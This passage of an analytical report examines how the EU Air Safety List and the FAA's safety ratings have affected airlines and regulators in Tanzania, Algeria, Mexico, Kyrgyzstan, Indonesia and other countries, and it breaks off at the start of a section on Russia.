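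Counting the airlines on the list underestimates how many the EU keeps out, because EASA can suspend a permit after granting it without any change to the list. In 2020 it suspended the permit of Pakistan International Airlines because it doubted that Pakistan's regulator could oversee its airlines properly. The airline could not fly to the EU for four years, yet no Pakistani airline was on the list in that period. EASA lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024, according to the Centre for Aviation's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and adds Air Tanzania*. By then Pakistan had hired the inspectors it lacked, and European officials had carried out unplanned remote checks on the regulator.

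An airline that holds a permit can still be put on the list. In June 2025 the Commission banned every airline in Suriname, including Surinam Airways, which had held a permit since 2016.

### Air Tanzania: from a failed application to a country-wide ban

Air Tanzania, the country's national airline, applied for a permit on 23 August 2023. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024), EASA found that the airline had lost control of its pilot training. In particular, it could not ensure that pilots' regular refresher courses covered every type of emergency, such as engine failures and fires. EASA also rejected the airline's plan for correcting the faults and refused the permit on 12 April 2024.

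Three weeks later the Commission asked Tanzania's regulator for documents about its own work. The documents showed unclear staffing, weak inspector training, missing manuals and safety problems that went unresolved for long periods. The Commission met the regulator in October and invited it and the airline to a hearing on 20 November.

Much of that hearing was about root causes. If an airline discovers that a pilot's fire training is out of date, it needs to train that pilot and also find out why nobody noticed. Perhaps it has no system for tracking when training is due. Unless it fixes the cause, the same thing will happen to another pilot. EASA had made one finding of the most serious kind against Air Tanzania and sixteen lesser ones. When asked for the root cause of the serious finding, the airline named the other sixteen. The regulator said that eleven of the nineteen findings it was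 tracking were now resolved, but it brought no evidence.

The Commission banned Air Tanzania on 13 December 2024. The immediate commercial effect was small. Travel Tomorrow reported that the airline had no European routes at the time, and it could not start any without a permit. The ban did close EU airspace to the airline's overflights, which the permit rules don't cover. It also gave Europeans a public warning about the airline's flights in Africa, eight months after EASA had refused the permit.

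In the week that the Commission banned Air Tanzania, a European team was in the country examining the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority and two other airlines, Precision Air and Coastal Travels. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025), the authority had too few qualified inspectors and had issued certificates of airworthiness without enough assurance that the aircraft met the requirements. At Coastal, wrong entries in a computer system had led to maintenance at the wrong intervals. The team thought the authority should have found many of the faults itself.

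The authority had another hearing in May 2025, which no Tanzanian airline attended. It considered its staff shortage solved because it had a recruitment plan, although new inspectors would need training before they could work. On 3 June 2025 the Commission extended the ban to every airline in Tanzania.

The ban on all Tanzanian airlines came less than two years after Air Tanzania's application. It included Precision Air, whose maintenance organisation the European team had judged satisfactory overall, though the team found gaps in pilot training there too. One airline's application can expose a whole country to scrutiny it might otherwise have avoided. That is useful for safety, but it may give a nervous regulator a reason to discourage its airlines from applying.

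### Air Express Algeria: a ban on one airline

The newest airline on the list is Air Express Algeria, which flies small turboprops and business jets. Its case was similar, except that the Commission banned only the one airline. It applied for a permit on 2 June 2025, and EASA refused it on 19 December, mainly because the airline could not show that it had a training programme for its pilots. The Commission banned it on 8 June 2026.

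*Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the European Commission's decision, records that at the hearing on 19 May the airline did not dispute any of EASA's findings, but could not explain the missing training records or show that all its pilots were fully qualified. It also emerged that the airline had already made several medical evacuation flights to the EU without the required permit, having wrongly treated them as private flights.

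The Algerian regulator did not do much better. It told the committee that the airline had corrected every fault but one and would fix the last in September 2026. The airline then said at its own hearing that the work would take until the end of the year. An ICAO audit in February 2025 had found serious shortcomings in Algeria's licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety issues. The regulator said it had carried out only 12 per cent of the corrective plans it had agreed with ICAO in three key areas.

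On this evidence the Commission might have considered banning every Algerian airline. Instead it asked member states to prioritise ramp inspections of Algerian aircraft. European teams had visited Tanzania and Suriname before the country-wide bans there, but none had visited the Algerian regulator before this decision, so the Commission had less first-hand evidence about Algeria's other airlines. However, the written criteria do not require a visit, and they leave the Commission to judge when a regulator's failures are bad enough to justify a country-wide ban.

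### How an airline gets off the list

An airline that thinks it now meets the standards can ask the Commission, directly or through its regulator, to remove it from the list. The Commission reviews the evidence, may send a team to check it, and takes a proposal to the Air Safety Committee after another hearing.

Since it was rewritten in 2023, the annex of criteria has also described good evidence. The airline or regulator must have corrected the faults in a lasting way, and the regulator should be able to show that it inspects airlines effectively and enforces the rules. Where poor oversight caused the ban, the country has to fix its regulator first, so even a well-run airline can't get the ban lifted by buying new aircraft.

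Armenia's experience shows how long it can take to get off the list. The Commission banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020. An ICAO audit in early 2024 found a serious fault in how the country certified airlines, which Armenia resolved by August. Armenia also hired and trained staff, revised its regulations and grounded unsafe aircraft. In November 2024 the Commission acknowledged this progress but said it still had too little evidence to relax the ban. Armenia submitted a detailed corrective plan the next month, and in June 2025 the Commission wanted to see the results on site before deciding. Armenian airlines were still on the list a year later.

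Other airlines return in stages. The Commission banned TAAG Angola Airlines in 2007, allowed it back with restrictions in 2009 and removed it from the list in 2019, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025). EASA put TAAG under closer surveillance in November 2024, and an audit in April 2026 found twelve new breaches, although TAAG had corrected an earlier serious one. The Commission first banned Blue Wing in June 2006, removed it from the list in November 2007 and banned it again less than three years later.

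Under the preamble to the 2005 regulation, a ban should come with appropriate help for the airline. EASA now runs technical assistance projects for regulators in banned countries, including training for inspectors and practice assessments. This makes the ban less purely punitive, but a regulator still needs its own government to pay for permanent staff. In Suriname, European inspectors found that lack of money had stopped refresher training. They also found that the aviation act had not changed since 2002, although ICAO had pointed out in 2009 that it did not give inspectors the power to enter premises and see documents.

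### The list in June 2026

The 48th update, in June 2026, left 154 airlines under a full ban. The figures in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), a copy of the Commission's press release, break down as follows:

- 126 airlines from 16 countries with inadequate safety oversight
- 22 Russian airlines, which the Commission lists individually
- 6 other individual airlines: Air Express Algeria, Air Zimbabwe, Avior Airlines of Venezuela, Iran Aseman Airlines, and Fly Baghdad and Iraqi Airways of Iraq

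Twelve of the 16 countries are in Africa: Angola, Tanzania, Sudan, Libya, Eritrea, Djibouti, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, and the two Congos. The other four are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname. The same update took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list.

This appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. Another may follow soon, because the Commission updated the list on 13 December 2024 and 8 December 2025.

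More than four-fifths of the banned airlines are on the list because of their regulators. The number of countries with such bans has changed little since 2009, although the number of airlines has risen and fallen. The 2009 row comes from a Commission report summarised by Parltrack, and the 2024 row comes from AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU*.

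| Update | Airlines under a full ban | Of these, under country-wide bans | Countries with such bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | At least 233 | At least 228 | 15 |
| June 2023 | 128 | 101 | 15 |
| December 2024 | 129 | 100 | 15 |
| June 2026 | 154 | 126 | 16 |

According to Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026), the number of banned airlines reached 169 in 2025. That year, the Commission extended its bans to all airlines from Tanzania and Suriname. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous flying has become because it counts every airline equally, whatever its size. Banning a country with twenty tiny operators raises it twenty times as much as banning a country with one large airline. The total also falls if a banned country's small airlines go out of business.

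### What travellers know about the list

The Commission wants the list to influence passengers as well as governments. EU law requires anyone selling a ticket to tell the buyer which airline will operate the flight. If that airline later goes on the list, the passenger may be entitled to a refund or another route, even for a flight outside Europe if it is part of a journey that began in the EU. For example, a tourist who had booked Paris to Zanzibar with a connection on a Tanzanian airline could refuse the second flight and claim under this rule.

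For the list's twentieth anniversary, the Commission published a Eurobarometer opinion survey conducted from 24 February to 1 March 2026. Half of Europeans said they knew of the list, but only 12 per cent check it before flying, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Awareness was among the highest in Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg.

Only 8 per cent said that they would book with a listed airline. *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that 81 per cent would take some kind of action and 36 per cent would avoid booking with the airline altogether. The Commission presents such answers as a clear effect on behaviour, but they are only what people say they would do. A traveller whose one convenient flight to a Nepalese trekking town is with a listed airline may book it anyway. And since so few people check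 the list, most would change their plans only if they heard about the ban from a travel agent, a website or a news story.

Seven in ten respondents thought the list was effective at protecting passengers, and 75 per cent trusted the EU to update it on safety grounds, without political or economic influence. If the same people answered the questions on awareness and trust, at least a quarter of respondents trusted the EU to update a list they hadn't known about.

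## Mexico: two downgrades and a third audit

Mexico has far more at stake in the American programme than many airlines on the EU list have in Europe, where they have never flown. Its 2021 downgrade affected 13 airlines flying 222 routes to the United States, according to *Desempeño de la Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil*, a review of the aviation regulator by Mexico's federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación. The FAA has put Mexico in Category 2 twice, in 2010 and 2021, and restored Category 1 both times. The FAA returned for a third audit in August 2026, and Mexican officials admit that it found the same shortages of money, technical staff and training as before.

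### Four months in 2010

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 on 30 July 2010, which Associated Press (2010) called an unusual step. Mexico had made significant improvements in the preceding months but still could not meet every standard, according to the FAA announcement in State Aviation Journal's *FAA Finds Mexico Does Not Meet ICAO Safety Standards*. Aeroméxico, the flag carrier, replied the same day that the FAA had audited the Mexican authority and that the result did not reflect the airlines' safety (AviationPros' *Aeromexico Comments on FAA Downgrade* (2010)). This described the programme fairly, but the freeze still applied to Aeroméxico.

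The FAA reviewed the authority again in November and restored Category 1 on 1 December (International Airport Review, *FAA Raises Safety Rating for Mexico*, 2010). Four months is enough time to rewrite manuals and clear a paperwork backlog, but hardly enough to recruit and train inspectors. At Mexico's request, the FAA agreed to keep providing technical help to "support and maintain" the changes (State Aviation Journal, *FAA Raises Safety Rating for Mexico*).

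The FAA had also suggested that year that Mexico set up a regulator with its own technical authority and more administrative independence from the transport ministry. The Mexican government created a new regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), nine years later, in October 2019, but the founding decree kept it inside the ministry and gave it the staff, equipment and money of the directorate it replaced. The FAA began its next assessment when AFAC was a year old.

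### Twenty-eight findings in 2021

The FAA assessed AFAC remotely in two sessions, from 19 to 30 October 2020 and from 8 to 11 February 2021. Portal Automotriz reported that the Mexican government later said only about a quarter of AFAC's staff were working in October because of Covid-19. That may have made it harder to produce records, but many of the 28 findings were about systems that AFAC did not have, and full staffing would not have changed those findings.

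The findings touched all eight critical elements of safety oversight. According to Auditoría Superior de la Federación, they included these faults:

- AFAC used mandatory circulars as national regulations, although these did not go through rigorous drafting or consultation with the industry.
- It had no system to make sure that its technical staff earned adequate pay compared with people in the industry, and it could not keep enough experienced people.
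- Its surveillance was too weak to catch errors in the certificates it had given airlines, or to ensure that pilots and air traffic controllers met ICAO's language requirements.
- It had no system for passing reports of failures and defects to the company responsible for an aircraft's design.
- The FAA team saw no evidence that AFAC took appropriate action when it discovered a fault.

The finding on pay helps explain some of the others, because when an inspector leaves over pay, an inexperienced replacement may miss errors the inspector would have caught.

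AFAC closed four of the findings during its final discussions with the FAA. The rest were still open on 25 May 2021, when the FAA downgraded Mexico for the second time. US airlines had to stop selling seats under their own codes on Mexican-operated flights, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). In the same announcement, the FAA offered its experts to help AFAC recover.

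### How Mexico regained Category 1

In July 2021 the two governments amended an old cooperation agreement so that four FAA specialists could make up to ten five-day visits to Mexico. They split the work on the 24 open findings into 97 smaller tasks. After six visits, the last ending on 1 April 2022, both sides had signed off all 28 findings.

In June 2022 the specialists carried out a trial run of a full assessment and recorded 39 non-conformities. Less than three months earlier, AFAC had had no open findings. AFAC had asked for the trial run, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*.

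These two results are compatible. To close a finding, AFAC had to show it had completed the tasks agreed for that fault. The trial run followed the protocols of a formal audit, so it could also find faults outside the plan and fixes that had not lasted. Some staffing tasks were mainly paperwork, such as comparing salaries with the industry's, reviewing job profiles and updating recruitment policies, so AFAC could complete them without retaining any more inspectors.

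AFAC did hire people, though. During 2021 its posts rose from 1,262 to 1,442, and 160 of the 180 new posts were for inspectors. The number of people in post rose faster, from 1,012 to 1,339, because AFAC also filled many vacancies. The government authorised the new posts in mid-February 2021, days after the FAA's second remote session and three months before the downgrade, so the threat of a bad rating may have increased recruitment as much as the rating itself did.

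At the end of 2021, 41 per cent of AFAC's inspectors had less than three years' service. AFAC had tried to calculate how many staff it needed, but some departments did not reply and it took no further action. It spent 42.7 million pesos on training that year, but its training programme did not specify who the courses were for or how many people should attend.

Changing the law was slower. ICAO issued five relevant amendments to its standards between 2018 and 2021. The Auditoría Superior de la Federación found that Mexico had brought between 77 and 90 per cent of each of four amendments into its rules, but none of the fifth, because that required the government to change the regulation on licences for aviation personnel. AFAC can draft such a change but can't enact it alone. This may be one reason it relied so heavily on circulars, which it could issue itself.

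The federal auditors also asked AFAC to work out why the 28 faults had arisen. AFAC sent them its procedure for answering ICAO's audit questions. The auditors rejected it because the procedure starts only when ICAO publishes its questions and does not examine how AFAC's organisation had produced the faults. European officials had similar trouble getting Air Tanzania to identify root causes.

The FAA's last audit of this round, in 2023, ended with no findings pending, according to Mexican media reports cited by El Quintana Roo. The government amended AFAC's founding decree on 12 September (AFAC circular, 2024), and the FAA restored Category 1 two days later. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) says the two regulators had worked closely for more than two years. Mexico had spent nearly 28 months in Category 2, seven times as long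 as in 2010.

### What the freeze cost

Mexico's National Tourism Business Council (CNET) and Cicotur, a tourism research centre, estimated in August 2022 that the downgrade had cost Mexican airlines 9.2 billion pesos, or about $460 million, according to Aviacionaldia's *Mexican airlines lost $460 million due to downgrading of category* (2022). By June 2023, industry sources told Reuters that the losses exceeded $1 billion. Diana Olivares, president of the airlines' trade association, called it "a huge loss", according to Aviacionline's *Diana Olivares* (2023).

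The first estimate works out to a little over $30 million a month since the downgrade, and the second to about $40 million. The two are at least similar in size, but any such estimate depends on a guess about how many flights the airlines would have added without the freeze, and the airlines had an interest in a high number.

The figures on market share are harder to blame on the FAA. CNET and Cicotur compared the Mexican airlines' share of international operations in the first four months of each year, Aviacionaldia reported:

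| January to April | Share of Mexican airlines | Mexico's rating at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31.8% | Category 1 |
| 2020 | 29.3% | Category 1 |
| 2021 | 22.3% | Category 1 |
| 2022 | 24.6% | Category 2 |

The share hit its lowest point before the downgrade in late May 2021. A year later, with the freeze in force, it was 2.3 percentage points higher. So the downgrade can't have caused the original fall, although it may have slowed the recovery. The freeze probably hurt the airlines more because the FAA imposed it while the pandemic was still holding down air travel, so they could not add new US services when demand returned.

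These figures also cover all international traffic, so they don't show how much of the US market shifted between airlines. American airlines faced no freeze and could add flights where Mexican airlines could not. AFAC expected them to take most of the passengers and income that Mexican airlines lost.

Whatever its exact size, the loss was large compared with the cost of inspection. AFAC recorded spending about 523 million pesos in 2021 on its programme for supervising and inspecting transport, and the loss that CNET and Cicotur estimated is nearly 18 times that. A government concerned only with the total loss would have paid for more inspectors long before the FAA's audit, but the airlines bear the loss, and the finance ministry, which controls the regulator's budget, has many other demands on its money.

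### The third audit

Mexico had held Category 1 for less than three years when the FAA assessed it again, from 10 to 14 August 2026, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2026). That week, three unnamed insiders described problems with certifying aviation English and a lack of trained staff, and one thought Mexico was doing worse than last time, according to El Financiero's *EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC y enciende alertas* (2026). Language requirements had also been a problem in 2021.

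The official count, which AFAC announced in October, looked better. The FAA had examined 339 items and made 21 observations, according to Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026). The FAA called for updated rules, circulars and manuals, and for stronger training, inspection and staffing. Mexico had seven fewer findings than in 2021 and, if each observation corresponds to one item, satisfied about 94 per cent of the items. Neither number is a good guide to the FAA's verdict, because failing one of the eight elements is enough for Category 2.

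The government reversed its plans for AFAC's budget during the audit. In September it asked for less money for AFAC in its 2027 budget proposal, according to a story linked in El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). On 20 October, six days after news of the 21 observations, *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (Na’a, 2026) reported that the government would give AFAC more money, hire 100 operational staff and introduce new regulatory measures.

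*Desaira México alertas aéreas* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reports that by early December AFAC had a commitment of up to 1.4 billion pesos, but that the finance ministry was withholding part of it until AFAC hired the specialists. The condition may stop AFAC from spending the money on something else, but it may also make recruitment harder, since AFAC has to attract specialists before it has all the funds.

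The airlines are poorly placed to withstand another freeze. Aeroméxico, Volaris and Viva together lost about $379 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because of fuel prices, according to *Aerolíneas Mexicanas; Prevalece su Estabilidad Financiera* (2026), an industry report on the Mexican stock exchange's website. They have also only just regained the chance to grow. In 2025 the US Department of Transportation blocked new flights from Mexico City's two main airports, under orders separate from the safety rating (EFE (2025)). It has since lifted its restrictions on flights from the capital, and the airlines say publicly that they expect no downgrade, according to CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes*. Two American agencies can restrict the same airlines, and some Mexicans suspect political motives. The columnist Garmendia (2026) warned in *La nueva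 auditoría de la FAA a la AFAC* against using AFAC's failings to attack Mexico.

FAA auditors are due back from 16 to 18 December to check how AFAC is dealing with the findings, according to El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026), published on 7 December. The article still puts the number of findings at 21, although ministry officials had said 19 a few days earlier. Mexico expects the formal result in February 2027 and stays in Category 1 until then.

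### A lasting regulator or a passing grade

The transport ministry has admitted that the same problems came up in all three audits over 15 years: too little money, too few technical staff, outdated training for inspectors and laws that lag behind international standards. Tania Carro, the deputy minister responsible for transport, told El Financiero that the current findings were the same as last time ("Son los mismos").

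Mexico clearly responds to the threat of losing American routes. The authority recovered its rating in four months in 2010, AFAC completed 97 tasks after the second downgrade, and the government found money for staff within days of the latest findings. But a government earns its rating for the state of its regulator at the time of the audit. Once Category 1 is back, airlines can grow again and the finance ministry has less reason to protect the inspectors' budget. After the FAA restored the rating in 2010, the next of the three audits came almost ten years later.

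The same findings could mean that nothing improved, or that a better regulator still has weaknesses in the same areas. ICAO keeps changing its standards, so even a competent regulator will have some rules to update whenever auditors arrive. An authority can also grow and still be short of staff if the airlines it oversees grow faster. Mexico now has a separate aviation agency, which it did not have in 2010. That agency, AFAC, employed hundreds more people at the end of 2021 than at the start of the year.

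The FAA's rating can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it has only two grades. More useful evidence would be how many inspectors AFAC employs two or three years after an upgrade, how long they stay and how their pay compares with what airlines offer. If those figures hold up when no audit is near, the pressure has produced lasting improvement. A rise before each audit followed by a fall would mean that the government has mostly learned how to pass.

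Outsiders can't compare the audits in detail because AFAC has sealed its records of the FAA's audits for five years on national security grounds. El Financiero had asked for information on the audit's progress and for AFAC's correspondence with the FAA. Carro said the information would stay confidential while the audit was under way. According to Montañez Romero, however, the authorities had disclosed preliminary findings in earlier audits.

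The secrecy has some legal background, since a 2017 agreement between two ministries recognised the aviation authority as a national security body. But the federal audit office later published a summary of all 28 findings from 2021, on matters such as salaries, training and manuals. A similar summary seems unlikely to endanger the country in 2026. Without one, Mexico's Congress and the airlines don't know exactly what is wrong with the regulator when they decide how much to spend on it or how strongly to demand reform.

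## Kyrgyzstan: a country-wide European ban lasting twenty years

The European Commission banned every Kyrgyz airline in October 2006 and removed them all from the EU Air Safety List in June 2026, almost twenty years later. The reforms that persuaded it were made mostly in the last four years of the ban. Kyrgyzstan is a Central Asian country of about seven million people, and its airlines had much less business in Europe than Mexico's had in the United States. Mexico had hundreds of American routes at stake in 2021 and recovered its rating in a little over two years.

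### What European experts found in 2006

The Kyrgyz aviation authority invited a team of European experts, who visited from 10 to 15 September 2006. The European Commission imposed the ban on 12 October. According to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1543/2006* (2006), the authority could not apply and enforce the safety standards that the Chicago Convention requires. Most of the airlines the team visited also had their principal place of business outside Kyrgyzstan, although ICAO's Annex 6 requires an airline to be based in the country that certifies it.

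The foreign bases probably help explain why the Commission banned every Kyrgyz airline. An inspector in Bishkek can't easily make an unannounced visit to a hangar in another country. If an airline keeps its jets, mechanics and managers abroad, the authority may know it only through paperwork, and the certificate it issues is then poor evidence that anyone has checked the aircraft. The Commission named 27 airlines, including British Gulf International Airlines.

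Two others, Phoenix Aviation and Star Jet, stayed off the list because the authority showed that it had withdrawn their certificates. In the same update, the European Commission removed 68 airlines from the list because the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Swaziland had withdrawn their certificates. Withdrawing certificates does not necessarily improve the regulator, however, and the Congolese authorities had also certified eight new airlines, which the Commission immediately added to the list.

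Kyrgyz airlines lost some business because of the ban. Before it, they flew to London, Birmingham, Amsterdam and five German cities, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026), though the list doesn't show how often they flew. The ban inconvenienced Kyrgyz travellers, but they could still reach Europe by changing planes in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. The government was therefore under much less pressure than Mexico's.

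### New airlines under an old ban

The European Commission named 16 Kyrgyz airlines on its December 2025 list. Only one, Avia Traffic, was on the 2006 list under the same name. AeroStan has the certificate number and three-letter code that belonged to Bistair-Fez Bishkek in 2006, so it is probably the same company renamed. Nearly all the other airlines on the 2006 list had gone, but the Commission still did not trust the authority that certified their successors.

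Kyrgyzstan tried and failed several times to meet European requirements in those years, according to bne IntelliNews. In 2011 its airlines made nine emergency landings. In one, a 37-year-old Tupolev with 88 people on board crash-landed in fog at Osh, injuring 25. In 2019 only nine of the country's 32 aircraft were flying.

The problem of airlines based abroad also seems to have persisted. Daryo, a Central Asian news site, reported that Sadyr Japarov, who became president in 2021, stopped the regulator from certifying new airlines. He also ordered it to inspect Kyrgyz airlines that operated abroad and had aircraft out of the country for more than a month. The order suggests that the authority had not solved the problem after 2006.

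The regulator, now called the State Civil Aviation Agency, traces its reforms to 2022 and resumed contact with the Commission in 2023. The ban had been in force since 2006, so it can't by itself explain why the government acted when it did. The government's plans for its own airline may be part of the reason. The state-owned Asman Airlines began flying in about 2024, and the government wants it to serve Europe, so the ban had become an obstacle to the state's own investment.

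### How Kyrgyzstan got off the list

The Commission responded to the renewed contact by having EASA provide technical help. EASA held one remote session and then sent a team to Kyrgyzstan to run a simulated EU assessment. In June 2025 the Commission reported that the simulation showed the regulator's structure suited its size but needed to work better in practice. Kyrgyz law also lacked some of ICAO's standards on licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, dangerous goods and safety management. The FAA had run a similar practice assessment for Mexico in 2022.

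In 2025 Kyrgyzstan also hired Catalin Radu, a former head of Kazakhstan's aviation regulator, as a consultant. The European Commission later praised the Kyrgyz regulator for making good use of outside experts, but did not name any.

By October 2025 the Kyrgyz parliament had adopted a new aviation law, and the regulator said it had doubled its staff for air operations, licensing and airworthiness. But the Commission would not send an assessment team until the law was in force and the regulator had recertified every airline under it. The Commission also wanted the number of airlines to match the regulator's capacity to oversee them. A government can meet that condition by hiring inspectors, having fewer airlines, or both.

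Kyrgyzstan did both. Between December 2025 and February 2026 the regulator reassessed all its airlines, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to 8, according to the European Commission. If the staff really doubled and none left, the number of inspectors per airline rose like this:

2 × (21 ÷ 8) = 5.25 times

Cutting the number of airlines contributed more to that rise (a factor of 2.6) than hiring did (a factor of 2). This calculation overstates the gain if the airlines that disappeared were the smallest, since they would have needed the least inspection. But it suggests that a small country could get a ban lifted quickly by closing weak airlines, which may be easier than training enough people to supervise them.

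The number of closures is uncertain. ch-aviation (2026), an industry news service, reported that the regulator had recently suspended five airlines' certificates, leaving seven active. Partway through the process, an official quoted in Kabar's *EU Air Safety List* said 11 airlines had been through certification. The five suspensions may be included in the Commission's larger total, or some may have come later. They may also be temporary, because an airline can get a suspended certificate back.

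A European team visited from 23 to 27 March 2026. It found a new generation of inspectors and a legal framework it considered acceptable. It also found weaknesses in refresher training, in keeping documents up to date and in the oversight of non-destructive testing, which mechanics use to look for hidden cracks without dismantling the part. The team also visited AeroStan and Avia Traffic and judged both satisfactory overall.

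At a hearing on 20 May, the Kyrgyz regulator said it had closed 19 of the team's 23 observations and 7 of its 12 recommendations. Six months earlier, the Armenian regulator had said it had closed 31 of 58 observations, but the European Commission could not confirm this because the regulator had relied on its own interpretation and had shown too little evidence. European inspectors in Armenia had also found completed checklists for requirements that nobody had really checked, and an aeroplane checklist used to certify a helicopter operator. The Armenian delegation played down several of these faults. The Kyrgyz delegation, by contrast, had analysed the root causes of its faults, and the committee accepted that Kyrgyzstan had made substantial progress.

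ICAO's role is less clear. Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan and EU Agreed to Remove Kyrgyzstan From Aviation Blacklist* says the results of an ICAO audit were the key factor in reconsidering the ban, but the Commission's published reasons for removing Kyrgyzstan don't mention one. A good audit may have helped persuade European officials to visit, but they based their decision on that visit and the hearing.

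In March 2026 Japarov also asked executives of Airbus and the leasing company BBAM to help get the country off the list, according to Interfax's *Kyrgyzstan expects to soon leave EU flight safety blacklist* (2026). That month the state airport company agreed to buy two Airbus A321s through BBAM. The Commission gave only safety reasons for its decision, and there is no sign that either company influenced it.

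No flights were ready to start when the ban ended. The two jets are due in March 2027, and the airport company plans to use them for flights to Germany, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). Asman Airlines will first need a third-country operator authorisation from EASA.

24.kg's *EU blacklist removal* reports that the airport company expects a European audit every six months for three years and warns that failing one could have consequences. The Commission's regulation is less specific, calling for close monitoring and regular reports before each meeting of the Air Safety Committee, and asking member states to prioritise ramp inspections of Kyrgyz aircraft. The Commission also stressed that the regulator needs continued government support and stable leadership, which is a reasonable concern because the reforms depended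 so heavily on the president.

### Indonesia and release airline by airline

The Commission lifted its ban on Indonesian airlines in stages. It had banned all of them in 2007, after two fatal crashes in Indonesia earlier that year. It cleared the national carrier, Garuda Indonesia, and three smaller airlines in 2009, then several more, and the rest in 2018.

No Indonesian airline was flying to Europe when the ban began, so Indonesia had even less traffic to lose than Kyrgyzstan, but it stood to gain more from having the ban lifted. Garuda wanted to return to Amsterdam and did so in 2010, within a year of the EU lifting its ban on the airline. Unlike Kyrgyz airlines, Indonesian airlines also had a domestic market, spread over thousands of islands, that was large enough to fund new jets and proper maintenance while Europe was closed to them.

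Indonesia's regulator had a different problem from Kyrgyzstan's, with about fifty airlines to oversee, many of them growing fast. The FAA kept Indonesia in Category 2 from 2007 to 2016, so it was not satisfied with the regulator until seven years after the Commission had let Garuda back into Europe. Both countries had outside help. Australia, which lost five citizens in a Garuda crash at Yogyakarta in 2007, paid for a transport safety programme in Indonesia. Kyrgyzstan's help came mainly from EASA and late in the ban.

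The Commission could already make exceptions when it banned the Kyrgyz airlines. Its October 2006 list exempted one Congolese airline, Hewa Bora Airways, from the ban on that country's airlines, but only for flights with one aircraft. No Kyrgyz airline had an exemption on that list or on the December 2025 list. Perhaps none met the safety standards, or any that did stood to gain too little European business to justify the work of proving it.

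Releasing an airline early from a country-wide ban rewards it for improving faster than its regulator. It also gives competitors an example to follow and spares passengers a ban that is no longer justified. But once the national carrier is flying to Europe again, the government has less reason to fix the regulator for the other airlines. In Indonesia, the last banned airlines were released nine years after Garuda.

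Exempting individual airlines carries a further risk, because an exempted airline still depends on the regulator whose failings led to the ban, and EASA has to keep doing part of that regulator's work. Angola has two exempted airlines, TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. In April 2025 EASA audited TAAG and found problems serious enough that it announced plans to suspend the airline's permit, but it relented in June after accepting a corrective plan. It also found that the Angolan regulator's supervision was incomplete and below international standards. The European Commission then said it might reconsider both exemptions. It sent the regulator four formal letters between June and December 2025 and still did not have complete answers by March 2026, but it left the exemptions in place in June 2026.

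The Commission picked out Indonesia's better airlines and let them into Europe, whereas Kyrgyzstan's own regulator shut down the weaker airlines before the Commission lifted the ban on the rest. The Kyrgyz method does more for domestic passengers, because an airline without an active certificate can't fly within the country either.

### Passengers who fly the banned airlines at home

An EU ban does not apply to flights from Bishkek to Osh, and a Kyrgyz passenger may have only banned airlines to choose from. The crash landing at Osh in 2011 happened five years into the ban.

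Suriname shows more clearly how little the ban does directly. European inspectors visited three Surinamese airlines in February 2025 and found the same serious faults in flight operations at all three. The European Commission reported that the national regulator had already recorded these faults, yet the airlines kept flying without restriction. The ban that followed in June kept them out of Europe but did not ground them in Suriname, where only the regulator that had tolerated the faults could do so.

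A ban can even set back safety in some ways. European inspectors no longer see a banned airline's aircraft at their own airports, so they lose a regular source of evidence about its maintenance. The airline also can't earn money on European routes, and it might have spent some of that money on newer jets.

People in a banned country benefit only if the ban leads their government to improve its regulator. In Kyrgyzstan that took most of two decades, and passengers flew under poor oversight in the meantime. The eventual reforms apply to domestic as well as international flights, since the same inspectors and rules cover both. A ban may also raise fares by leaving fewer airlines, and a traveller who can't afford the flight to Osh faces a long drive over mountain passes.

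Removal from the list doesn't guarantee safe flights either. In October 2018, four months after the last Indonesian airlines came off the list, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed on a domestic flight, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found faults in Boeing's design as well as in the airline's maintenance and the crew's response, so European officials could hardly have predicted the crash by assessing Indonesia's regulator.

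On 7 July 2026, a month after the ban ended, a plane from the Kyrgyz airline TezJet made an emergency landing in Bishkek and spilled fuel on the runway, closing the airport, according to Interfax's *Bishkek airport suspends all flights after TezJet emergency landing* (2026). Well-regulated airlines also make emergency landings, so whether Kyrgyzstan investigates such incidents properly is a better test of its reforms. EASA's simulation had found that the country had not fully settled who was responsible for investigating them.

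## Russia in 2022 and the charge that ratings are political

The action against Russian airlines is harder to separate from politics than the ban on Kyrgyz ones. The European Commission and the FAA both acted in April 2022, saying Russia was breaking aviation safety standards. Weeks earlier, the EU and the United States had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine. Critics in Africa and Mexico also suspect political or commercial motives behind the treatment of their own countries.

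### How hundreds of jets lost their certificates

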